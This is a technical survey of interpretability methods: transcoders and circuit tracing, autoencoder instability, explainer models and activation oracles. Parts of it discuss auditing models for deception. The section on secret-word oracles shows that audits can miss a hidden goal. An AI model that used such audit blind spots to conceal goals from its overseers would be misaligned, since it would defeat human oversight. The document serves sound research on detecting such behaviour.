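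An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network but not how the network computes the next ones. Researchers use transcoders to describe that computation. Most language models are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately. A transcoder is trained to produce an MLP's output from its input using sparse features, so it is a surrogate for one component of the target.

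### Circuit tracing

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all of a language model's MLPs at once. Their cross-layer transcoder has features at every layer ℓ, which read the residual stream xˡ there and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}.$$

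JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷˡ and the real MLP output yˡ, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The largest version of the 18-layer replacement had the same most likely next token as the target on 50% of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the target completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so 50% is not an estimate of agreement on ordinary text. The transcoder's reconstruction error averaged only about 11.5%, but an error in one layer changes what the next layer receives, and the transcoder was not trained on such altered inputs.

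To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a second version, the local replacement model. They run the target on the prompt and record each layer's error, eˡ = yˡ − ŷˡ, where yˡ is the MLP's output and ŷˡ is the features' reconstruction of it. They then add this error back as a constant. If the MLP's output is 10 and the features reconstruct 8, the error term adds the other 2. They also take the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the normalisation scaling factors from the target's run and hold them fixed.

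The local replacement model now gives exactly the target's output, but this is not evidence that its features are right. If every feature were zero, the error terms would equal the full MLP outputs and the match would still be perfect. Error terms are also specific to each prompt, so the missing 2 might be 5 on the next prompt, and we could not predict that from the features.

With these parts fixed, the effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times a weight. Ameisen and colleagues draw these effects as a graph running from the prompt's tokens to the output. Error terms appear in the graph as nodes that influence later features but have no inputs, so an explanation cannot be traced back past them. When a request for malware was disguised in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led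 Haiku to refuse.

Fixing the attention patterns also leaves part of the computation unexplained. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier word "Sally" but does not show the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word.

### Testing the graph on the target

The graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues test it on the target. They choose a group of related features, reverse the sign of their activations, and add the resulting change to the target's MLP outputs over a range of layers. If the graph is right, only the features downstream of the group should change in response.

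For "36+59=", the graph for Haiku had one path that computed the last digit of the sum and others that estimated its size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size paths stayed mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was the one 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should likewise have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. These results are good evidence that Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the size, but weaker evidence for the details of each path.

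These tests were also fairly lenient, because Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, looked mainly at the direction of the effect and reported the range of layers where it was largest. In a more systematic test, they switched off individual features in the target, compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned, and found a rank correlation of 0.72.

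Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the target. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Replacements with larger transcoders matched the target's next token more often but responded to the changes less like the target. The sizes of their effects diverged more from the target's, and there were signs that the directions did too. They suspect that the fixed normalisation explains much of the error in size.

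The cross-layer design may itself make the replacement model's mechanism differ from the target's. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a set of ordinary single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. Its graph is easier to read, but if the target strengthens the signal step by step, the graph omits those steps.

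### The proxy fidelity problem

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the general difficulty the proxy fidelity problem. Two models can produce the same outputs using different algorithms, so a readable proxy may contain features and circuits that the target lacks, or omit a mechanism that the target has. Their example is a team that searches a replacement model for circuits that produce deception and finds none. The team can conclude only that the replacement has no such circuit, which is weak evidence that the target is safe.

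Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function from the target's. They hope to make this less likely by training on varied text and matching every layer's activations, not just the final output. Matching every layer rules out many other ways of computing the output, but the computation between two matching layers can still differ.

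The error terms can reveal a mechanism that the replacement model is missing. If the mechanism is active on a prompt and the features do not reproduce its effect, the effect appears as error, so large error nodes mean that the search is incomplete. But the errors will be small if the features reproduce the effect through a different mechanism, or if the missing mechanism is inactive on the prompts tested.

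Barez and colleagues consider interchange interventions a promising remedy. Geiger and colleagues developed the technique to test whether a network carries out the steps of a simpler causal model. It can be illustrated with the two programs that add three numbers in a different order. The target first computes b + c, stores it in a hidden value H, and then adds a. The replacement first computes S = a + b and then adds c. An analyst who cannot read the target's code suspects that H plays the same role as S. She tests this as follows:

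1. She picks a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 7).
2. She runs the replacement on the source input and records S, which is 4 + 5 = 9.
3. She runs the replacement on the base input but overwrites S with 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12, which is her prediction for the target.
4. She runs the target on the source input and records H, without needing to know what it means. Its value is 5 + 7 = 12.
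5. She runs the target on the base input but overwrites H with that value. The output is 1 + 12 = 13.

The prediction was 12, so H does not play the role of S. She needs to repeat the test with many pairs, because some give the same answer by coincidence. For example, with (4, 5, 6) as the source, both outputs would be 12. If the target stored a + b in H, its output would match the prediction for every pair.

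An interchange intervention also has an advantage over reversing a feature's sign, because it inserts a value that the target produced on a real input. Reversing the sign may put the target in a state that no input would cause, and its behaviour in that state may be unrepresentative.

Testing a replacement model's mechanism requires knowing which part of the target corresponds to each step of the replacement. A transcoder, unlike a decision tree, provides this correspondence, because each of its features reads from and writes to particular directions in the target's activations. Access to the activations therefore makes the mechanism testable but does not guarantee that it is correct.

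The test works less well for the deception example. Suppose the target also adds 100 whenever a is 77. A replacement that computed b + c but lacked this rule would pass every interchange test on inputs without a 77. Interchange interventions can therefore confirm that the target uses a mechanism found in the replacement, but they cannot rule out other mechanisms in the target. Barez and colleagues also suggest using these interventions as a training objective, which would penalise a replacement for responding differently from the target. They also suggest a mathematical limit on how far the two models' computations can differ for a given reconstruction error, which would address missing mechanisms more directly.

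### The random seed

If a sparse autoencoder finds the target's real units of computation, another one trained the same way should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two autoencoders on one MLP of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same text in the same order, so they differed only in their initial weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize average similarity, and counted a feature as shared if the pair's encoder directions and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

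The autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. For a larger autoencoder trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more autoencoders on Pythia increased the share of matched features only slowly. With nine of them, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight.

Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed, and other work on GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose point out that those autoencoders were smaller and used ReLU. In their own tests, ReLU autoencoders agreed more than TopK ones, and longer training increased the overlap. Adding features reduced it, so larger autoencoders are not converging on a single list of features.

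Features that appear in only one run can still be easy to understand. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court case citations, and a written description of it predicted well where it would activate. The feature matched to it in the other run responded to word fragments and had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher with only the second autoencoder might not have found a feature for these citations and could have wrongly concluded that Pythia did not represent them. This is a mild form of the proxy fidelity problem, caused only by the choice of random seed.

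Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, find that the disagreement between runs matters less than one would expect from the percentages. Across several models and types of autoencoder, the features that reappeared between runs carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. They also tended to lie in the same subspaces of the activation space from run to run, even though their directions differed, much as one surveyor can map a field using north and east while another uses north-east and north-west.

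On this account, separate runs often divide the same information differently. This supports using groups of features as evidence about the target, as Ameisen and colleagues do when they suppress several features at once. It gives less support to claims about a single feature, unless that feature reappears in other runs. Paulo and Belrose similarly recommend treating a set of features as a useful way to divide the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

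### The text used for fitting

The text used to train an autoencoder can change its features more than switching the target model does. In 2024, researchers trained two autoencoders on activations from the same chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They used text from the Pile, a collection of mostly web pages, books and code, for one and conversations with chatbots for the other. They then tested how well each autoencoder's features could approximate the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. A single feature from the chat autoencoder did about as well as 32 features from the Pile autoencoder. Suppressing that feature in the target also reduced its refusals of harmful requests more effectively than suppressing the best Pile feature.

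A general fidelity score would hardly have revealed the problem. On chat text, the Pile autoencoder scored 95% and the chat autoencoder 96%, where 0% means that the reconstruction damages the model's predictions as much as deleting the activations, and 100% means no damage. The Pile contains few refusals, so an autoencoder with a limited number of features gains little by learning one for refusals.

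The researchers also fitted autoencoders to the base version of Qwen, which had not yet been trained for chat. The one trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than an autoencoder fitted to the chat model itself on the Pile. These results are preliminary because they come from a very small model, with one training run for each combination of model and dataset, and the effect could be larger or smaller in bigger models.

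An autoencoder trained on a base model often works on its chat version. For Mistral-7B and Qwen, inserting the base model's autoencoder into the chat model reduced its predictive performance by almost the same amount as inserting the chat model's own autoencoder, once the researchers excluded tokens with unusually large activations, which were fewer than 1% of all tokens. The base model's autoencoder did not work on the chat version of Gemma 2B, where the base and chat weights differ unusually widely. So a shared origin helps, provided later training has not changed the weights too much.

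However, features may not keep their meaning even when reconstruction is good. Later work found that some features from base models become active on harmful instructions in the chat model. Labels written for the base model could therefore describe these features wrongly in the chat model.

In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved autoencoders between language models of different sizes. They fitted a linear map (plus a constant) from one model's residual stream to the other's and used it to convert the autoencoder's weights. They found that small and large models represent information in very similar ways, so researchers can save computing power by training an autoencoder on a small model first. The method still needs access to the larger model's internals because the map is fitted to both models' activations.

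The features can also miss information that the activations contain. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Google's Gemma 2 that distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Simple classifiers trained directly on the residual stream outperformed the sparse features.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, made much smaller changes to their targets. They trained a two-layer transformer to close brackets in sequences such as "([]{})", using 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. Its second attention layer compares lists of 32 numbers, called keys and queries, to find the bracket that needs closing. They ran the model on 1,000 training sequences, found the directions in which the keys and queries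 varied most, and discarded the other directions. They left all the other weights unchanged.

With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, the original still closed almost every bracket correctly, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Even with eight directions, the simplified model failed in some cases that the original got right on sequences nested 11 or 12 deep. A researcher who studied only the simplified model would have concluded that the original had learned a cruder rule than it actually had.

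Friedman and colleagues think the main directions captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. Those facts were enough for familiar sequences, but unfamiliar ones required finer distinctions, which were lost because they accounted for little of the variation. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reproduces the effect in a small network trained to detect an easy feature and a hard one. The network identified the easy feature perfectly when only two directions were kept, but it could only guess at the hard one with fewer than four.

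Another simplification instead overstated the original model's accuracy. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to its highest-scoring bracket rather than spread its attention over several. The simplified model matched the original in every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. This change used no data, so fitting on a wider range of inputs would not have prevented the error.

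Larger models that completed computer code showed similar gaps. After training on Java, the simplified models matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was copying a word from earlier in the code, where simplifying one attention head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. Java code with more deeply nested brackets showed no clear gap, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. These models were all small, but the bracket experiment is strong evidence that sharing nearly every weight with the target doesn't ensure agreement on new inputs.

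### Surrogates for concept-based explanations

Sparse features are one way to explain a network through concepts, such as wheels or fur for an image classifier. A concept explanation usually gives each concept a direction in the activations and an importance score. To test whether the explanation accounts for the target's output, a researcher needs a surrogate that calculates an output from the explanation. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) argues that earlier surrogates added too much computation of their own.

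Their own surrogate, SURF, simply multiplies the strength of each concept in an image by its importance and adds the results. For label i,

$$\hat{y}_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{i,k}\,P(h;V_i)_k,$$

where h is the image's activations at the final layer, V_i the concept directions for that label, P(h; V_i)ₖ the strength of concept k, and α its importance. Kumar and Ahuja then compare the surrogate's probabilities with the target's across all labels, using half the sum of the absolute differences. An error of 0 means the probabilities are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap at all.

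They checked SURF and two earlier measures on three explanations of known quality. The first used the target's own final-layer weights and was therefore perfect. The second kept the same directions but gave them random importance scores, and the third was entirely random. One earlier measure, from a method called ICE, gave the second explanation a perfect score because it ignores importance. The other, from ConceptSHAP, trains a network with a million parameters to turn concepts into outputs. One version of this measure matched the target's top label on 9% of images with the perfect explanation and on 98% with the entirely random one, presumably because the extra network had learned to classify the images itself. SURF's error rose as the explanations got worse, from 0 to 0.862 to 0.883.

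Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven explanation methods on an image classifier, with five concepts per label.

| Method | Same top label as the target | Error in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |

Four methods matched the target's top label about 99% of the time, but their errors in the probabilities ranged from 0.195 to 0.628. On a second task, estimating age from a photograph, the sparse autoencoder surrogate's estimates differed from the target's by 3.67 years on average.

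Kumar and Ahuja attribute much of the error to the images used for fitting. Most of the methods find the concepts for a label using only images with that label, so the concepts for "cat" describe a photograph of a lorry badly, and the surrogate gets the probability of "cat" wrong for that photograph. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD also add a term for whatever the concepts miss. Like the error terms in circuit tracing, this term improves the match but cannot be part of a readable explanation.

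Kumar and Ahuja say that SURF measures faithfulness, but it compares outputs, so it measures fidelity. A high error means that a weighted sum of the concepts, using their importance scores, does not account for the output. SURF applies only to the final layer, where the target's own calculation is also a weighted sum, so a linear surrogate could in principle match that calculation exactly.

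## Language models trained to describe a model's activations

The features of a sparse autoencoder need labels before they can explain anything, and several research groups now train language models to write such descriptions. This explainer model takes a vector from inside the target model as part of its input and describes what the vector represents. The explainer doesn't need to have anything in common with the target, but most start as copies of it because a copy already works with the same kind of activations.

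### The privileged access hypothesis

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explainer model does better if it starts as a copy of the target model in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. Their privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own internal computations will do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. They fine-tuned a copy of the target and left the target unchanged, so even the model that explains "itself" has slightly different weights from the model it explains.

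In the main experiment, the target was Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The training worked as follows:

1. Li and colleagues took a direction v in the target's residual stream. For training, they used the features of published sparse autoencoders.
2. They looked up a description of v, such as "city names", on Neuronpedia, a website that collects machine-written labels for features.
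3. They put v into the explainer's prompt in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go. The prompt asked, for example, what v means at layer 12.
4. They trained the explainer to reply with the description.

If the explainer's residual stream is wider than the target's, v does not fit. Li and colleagues then multiply it by a matrix Π, called a projection, with a separate matrix for each layer ℓ of the target. If d is the correct description of v, training minimises

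$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{v,\ell}\big[\log p_{\text{explainer}}(d\mid \Pi_\ell v,\ \ell)\big].$$

They scored the descriptions in two ways. First, for 1,550 features kept out of training, another language model rated how closely each description matched the Neuronpedia label. Second, they computed a simulator score, which does not need a label. A language model reads only the description and predicts where in a text v will be active, and the score is the correlation between this prediction and v's real activity, multiplied by 100. If v is active on "Tokyo" and "Paris" but not on "rice", the description "city names" will score well and "Asian culture" will score badly.

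The simulator score is the more trustworthy of the two, because many of the labels are wrong. Li and colleagues read 100 descriptions that the rating model had scored zero and found the explainer at fault in only about 27, not counting features that are active too rarely to characterise. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". Neuronpedia labelled it as technical terms about computation, while the explainer correctly described it as phrases that compare or contrast.

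### Results for Llama-3.1-8B

Li and colleagues also used the simulator score to test the explainers on vectors unlike those in training. The last column of the table is for full activations, which combine everything the target represents at one point in a text. The similarity column uses a dot product to compare the explainer's activations with the target's on the same text.

| Explainer | Similarity to target's activations | New features (rating) | New features (simulator) | Full activations (simulator) |
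|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | – | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 21.5% | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | – | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Lookup of the nearest training feature | – | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
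| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five tries | – | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained its own activations far better than Qwen3-8B did, and better than Llama-3.1-70B, which is nearly nine times its size. But Llama-3-8B explained them about as well. The two Llama 8B models' scores on full activations differed by 0.4, less than the standard error of either, and Llama-3-8B was slightly ahead on the rating. The hypothesis, taken literally, therefore fails for this pair. Li and colleagues describe the result as an advantage for the target "and its variants", and suggest that explanation quality depends on how similar the two models' activations are.

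### Architecture or shared lineage?

Qwen3-8B shows that a similar architecture is not enough. Like Llama-3.1-8B, it is a transformer with 32 attention heads and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, though it has 36 layers to Llama's 32 and somewhat smaller MLPs. Despite these similarities, the similarity between the two models' activations is practically zero.

We should expect this of two networks trained separately, even if they represent the same things. Suppose one network represents law as the direction (1, 0) and medicine as (0, 1), while another has them the other way round. If we swap the second network's remaining weights to match, the two give identical outputs. But an explainer made from the second network would describe the first network's law vector as medicine. With thousands of coordinates, two networks that start from different random weights have almost no chance of arriving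 at the same arrangement.

The case of Llama-3-8B is harder to interpret because the model has several things in common with the target, Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues say that the two have the same architecture and very similar training, on about 15 trillion tokens each. Llama-3.1-8B was trained further on longer texts and more languages, which they call continual pre-training. That term usually means continuing from an existing model's weights, but they do not specify whether those weights came from Llama-3-8B.

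The similarity figures suggest that Llama-3-8B and the target share weights from some stage of training. At 96.6%, Llama-3-8B is closer to the target than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta made by training the target further. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce such a close match. Llama-3-8B therefore probably succeeds because of shared lineage rather than shared architecture, though this is an inference from the activations, not a documented fact about how Meta built the models.

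A cleaner test would use an explainer with the target's architecture and training data but different initial weights. None of the five explainers meets these conditions. The Pythia models that Tang and colleagues trained for their work on subliminal learning would meet them, but they may be too small to write good descriptions.

### A sibling that explained the target better

When Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Google's Gemma-2-9B as the target, its instruction-tuned version, which Google had trained further to follow requests, explained the target better than the target itself did. The instruction-tuned version scored 57.1% on the rating, compared with 43.5% for Gemma-2-9B, 34.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 32.4% for looking up the nearest training feature.

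Li and colleagues attribute this to the abilities that instruction tuning adds, which in this case outweighed any loss of similarity. That is plausible, since an explainer needs skill at describing activations as well as activations close to the target's. With Llama, instruction tuning made little difference to the rating and slightly lowered the simulator scores. Nobody has yet shown how to predict which effect will be larger. The Gemma comparison also used only the rating, which depends on the imperfect labels.

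### Predicting the effect of an intervention

A description of what activates a feature doesn't cover what the feature does, so Li and colleagues also trained explainers to predict the results of two experiments on the target model.

In activation patching, which works like an interchange intervention, the target runs on one prompt, such as "Paris is the capital of", with some of its activations replaced by those from another, such as "Rome is the capital of". The explainer receives the prompt, the inserted activation and its location, and predicts whether the target's answer will change and what it will be. In input ablation, the target answers a multiple-choice question that contains a hint, such as "The answer is B", and the explainer, given only text, predicts what the target would answer without the hint.

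The table shows how often the explainer's whole prediction was right. The "no activation" column gives results for another explainer, which Li and colleagues trained without the inserted vector.

| Target | Explainer | Patching | Patching, no activation | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 59.9% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | – | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 45.2% | 63.8% |
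| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | – | 56.7% |

Each model was the best explainer of itself. Because this held when the models swapped roles, general ability cannot account for the whole pattern. Training was essential, since Qwen correctly predicted only 5% of its own patching results before it. In the ablation test, the untrained Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the hint had decided the answer in about half of them.

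The runs without the activation show that the explainers did not depend much on the target's internal states. Removing the activation lowered Qwen's score by 4.1 percentage points, less than half of its 9.9-point lead over Llama. Even without the activation, each model predicted its own patching results better than the other model did with the activation.

An explainer can do well without the activation because the prompt and location alone are informative. Li and colleagues balanced the data to prevent this, but some patterns remained. In Llama's training set, changing the activation at the original answer option in the second quarter of the layers altered the output in 1,266 of 1,318 cases. A copy of the target also tends to choose the same answer to the original question as the target, which gives it an advantage whenever changing the activation has no effect.

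A copy of Qwen can solve the ablation test in the same way. It can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. Its success is evidence that it resembles the target, but much weaker evidence that it can detect what the hint did. The test is therefore closer to predicting a model's behaviour from its inputs and outputs than to describing its activations.

### The translation objection

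Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such results do not show self-knowledge. They point out that a model always computes in its own representational space, whereas an explainer built from a different model must first learn a translation. The target's advantage would then come from how networks are built. They did not rerun Li and colleagues' experiments to test this objection.

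Singh and colleagues also set a higher standard than Li and colleagues do. They say introspection requires a state that represents another of the model's states as such. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain length. The rule falls short because it could be highly accurate without monitoring anything in the sense they intend. Li and colleagues claim only that some models make better explainers than others, so both papers can be right.

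The best evidence for the translation objection comes from Li and colleagues' own work with Llama-3.1-70B. Its residual stream is 8,192 numbers wide, so each layer needs a projection with about 33.5 million entries. In one version, these started as random numbers. In the other, Li and colleagues first ran both models on ordinary web text and fitted the projection so that the target's activations, once projected, came as close as possible to the explainer's:

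$$\min_{\Pi_\ell}\ \big\lVert h^{\text{explainer}}_\ell-\Pi_\ell\,h^{\text{target}}_\ell\big\rVert_2.$$

This step used no descriptions, so it didn't teach the explainer what any feature means, but it raised the score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8. On new features, the simulator score rose from 39.5 to 45.2, about the same as the target model's 45.1. Much of the larger model's disadvantage therefore came from the lack of a good translation. For the kind of vector used in training, a better translation eliminated the disadvantage on one of the two measures.

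However, the random projection was an unusually severe handicap. Li and colleagues trained both the 70B model and its projections with LoRA, which allows only restricted changes, so a random projection could never become an arbitrary new matrix. The rise to 33.8 therefore partly reflects how bad the starting point was.

Looking up the nearest training feature is a useful comparison because it requires neither translation nor self-knowledge. It only compares the target's vectors with one another. On full activations, the lookup scored 38.9, more than Qwen or either version of the 70B model. On new features, where the explainers had practised translating similar vectors, both models beat it. We would expect this pattern if, as the translation objection holds, the foreign explainers could describe features well but what they had learned about translating them did not carry over to full activations.

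Results with less training data support the same conclusion. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the data, Llama reached 71% of its final rating and Qwen reached 35% of its own. They were about 29 points apart, compared with 6 after full training. On full activations, though, Qwen remained far behind however much data it had. Li and colleagues present these results as a practical reason to prefer self-explanation, since descriptions are expensive to produce. This remains a good reason even if the savings come entirely from not having to learn a translation.

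Some of the advantage is still unexplained. With the pre-trained projection, the 70B model was 16 points short of the target on full activations. Self-knowledge could explain this gap, but so could the imperfect translation, which reached a similarity of only 21.5%. Qwen had no pre-trained projection. (Li and colleagues list it among the models whose width required a projection, but elsewhere give it the same width as Llama.) Chen and colleagues successfully moved sparse autoencoders between models with a linear map, which suggests that a better translation is possible. If a well-translated foreign explainer matched the target on full activations, little would be left for self-knowledge to explain.

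The objection doesn't apply to input ablation, because that test has no vector to translate, and Qwen's lead over Llama was largest there. But a copy of the target tends to give the target's answers, which accounts for that lead without any self-knowledge. For someone who only wants accurate descriptions, the source of the advantage matters less than the fact that a model closely related to the target can replace it as the explainer.

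### Activation oracles

Li and colleagues' explainers answer a few fixed kinds of question. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer any question about a set of activations, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues introduced the name in *Activation Oracles* (2025), which builds on an earlier method called LatentQA.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe how the oracles work. The target and the oracle are usually the same chat model with different LoRA adapters, so they share all their other weights. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle's adapter on about a million examples, including questions about system prompts and predictions of the text around an activation. To ask a question, the researcher records the target's activations h at several tokens and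 adds them to the oracle's own activations r at placeholder tokens in its prompt:

$$\tilde r=r+s\,\lVert r\rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

The number s is normally 1. If h is (3, 4), with length 5, and r has length 10, the oracle receives an extra (6, 8). It therefore gets the direction of the target's activation but not its length. The method does not translate between the two models' activation spaces, so it relies on the oracle and the target using the same directions for the same things.

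An oracle can answer correctly without finding anything in the activations that was missing from the text. Activations contain much information about nearby words, so the oracle can reconstruct the passage and answer from that, as any language model could given the passage. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). They suspect that LatentQA's training questions encourage it, and may even reward guessing, because the activations often lack the information needed to answer. They instead give the oracle activations from the first part of a model's written reasoning and ask about the rest, which is hard to infer from the words so far.

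Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments by Ji-An and colleagues, who had asked language models to predict labels calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words predicted some of these labels at least as well. When Singh and colleagues created another set of labels that were unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell nearly to the level of always choosing the more common label. Answering a question about activations therefore doesn't always require access to them.

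Karvonen and colleagues saw this in an informal test. They asked Qwen3-8B to describe the film *Her* and found three errors among fourteen details. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, and two of those were errors. But asking Qwen itself follow-up questions about its answer worked about as well, so they did not pursue the idea.

### Blind spots

An oracle can't pass a secret-word test just by reconstructing the text (text inversion). Researchers train the target model to give hints about a word without ever writing it, then ask the oracle for the word.

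Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, used this game to test whether an oracle improves when it trains on the target's own activations. They gave each copy of Qwen3-8B one of five secret words, including "leaf" and "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. The oracles differed only in which model supplied the activations. They all started from the same Qwen weights and used the same training questions, none of which was about the secret.

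| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Named the secret word | Named it or something close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret as the target | 35% | 51% |

The oracle with the best-matched training data therefore performed worst. These figures are for targets trained only on the hinting game. All the oracles did worse on targets that also learned to refuse direct questions, and the differences between oracles were smaller, but the matched oracles still had no reliable advantage.

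Each oracle was worse only at finding the secret of the model it was trained on. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained a target to hide both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse.

The oracle still contained the information, since a simple classifier could identify the secret from its activations with accuracy well above the 20% expected from guessing. Removing the oracle's adapter from layers 18 to 23 restored much of the probability the oracle gave to the right word. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that training had changed how the oracle turns the information into an answer. The oracle probably learned to disregard traces of the secret because they were present throughout training but were never part of a correct answer.

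The experiment used only one base model, five words and an artificial kind of secret. It is still a serious warning for anyone auditing a model, because a hidden goal might also leave a trace in most of the model's activations. An oracle trained on that model could then report everything except the goal. The experiment also suggests a remedy, which is to train the oracle on activations from the model before it acquired the secret, but this requires access to that earlier model.

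### Confidence

An oracle usually gives an answer whether or not the activations support one, so its users need to know which answers to trust. Torrielli and colleagues tested several measures of confidence on four oracles in a version of the secret-word game with 20 possible words. For one measure, they asked the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. For another, called forced choice, they calculated the probability the oracle gave to each of the 20 words and used the highest as its confidence.

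They judged each measure by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless measure scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Oracle | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, forced choice | Written confidence | Forced-choice confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.94 |
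| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.96 |

The confidence scores that the oracles wrote did not help tell right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. Torrielli and colleagues think this is because chat models tend to state high confidence whatever they are asked.

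The oracles did much better with forced choice, which also shows that they had more information than their free answers contained. Most of the wrong free answers were general terms such as "secret" or "password", often copied from the question, rather than any of the 20 words. For a third to a half of these samples, the oracles picked the right word under forced choice.

But an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of 20 candidates. Torrielli and colleagues suggest asking the oracle the same question twenty times and using the share of identical answers as the confidence. With standard sampling randomness, this method scored between 0.72 and 0.89. For example, when the secret word was "blue", one oracle gave 100% as its confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one, but it repeated the right answer in 75% of samples and the wrong one in only 10%.

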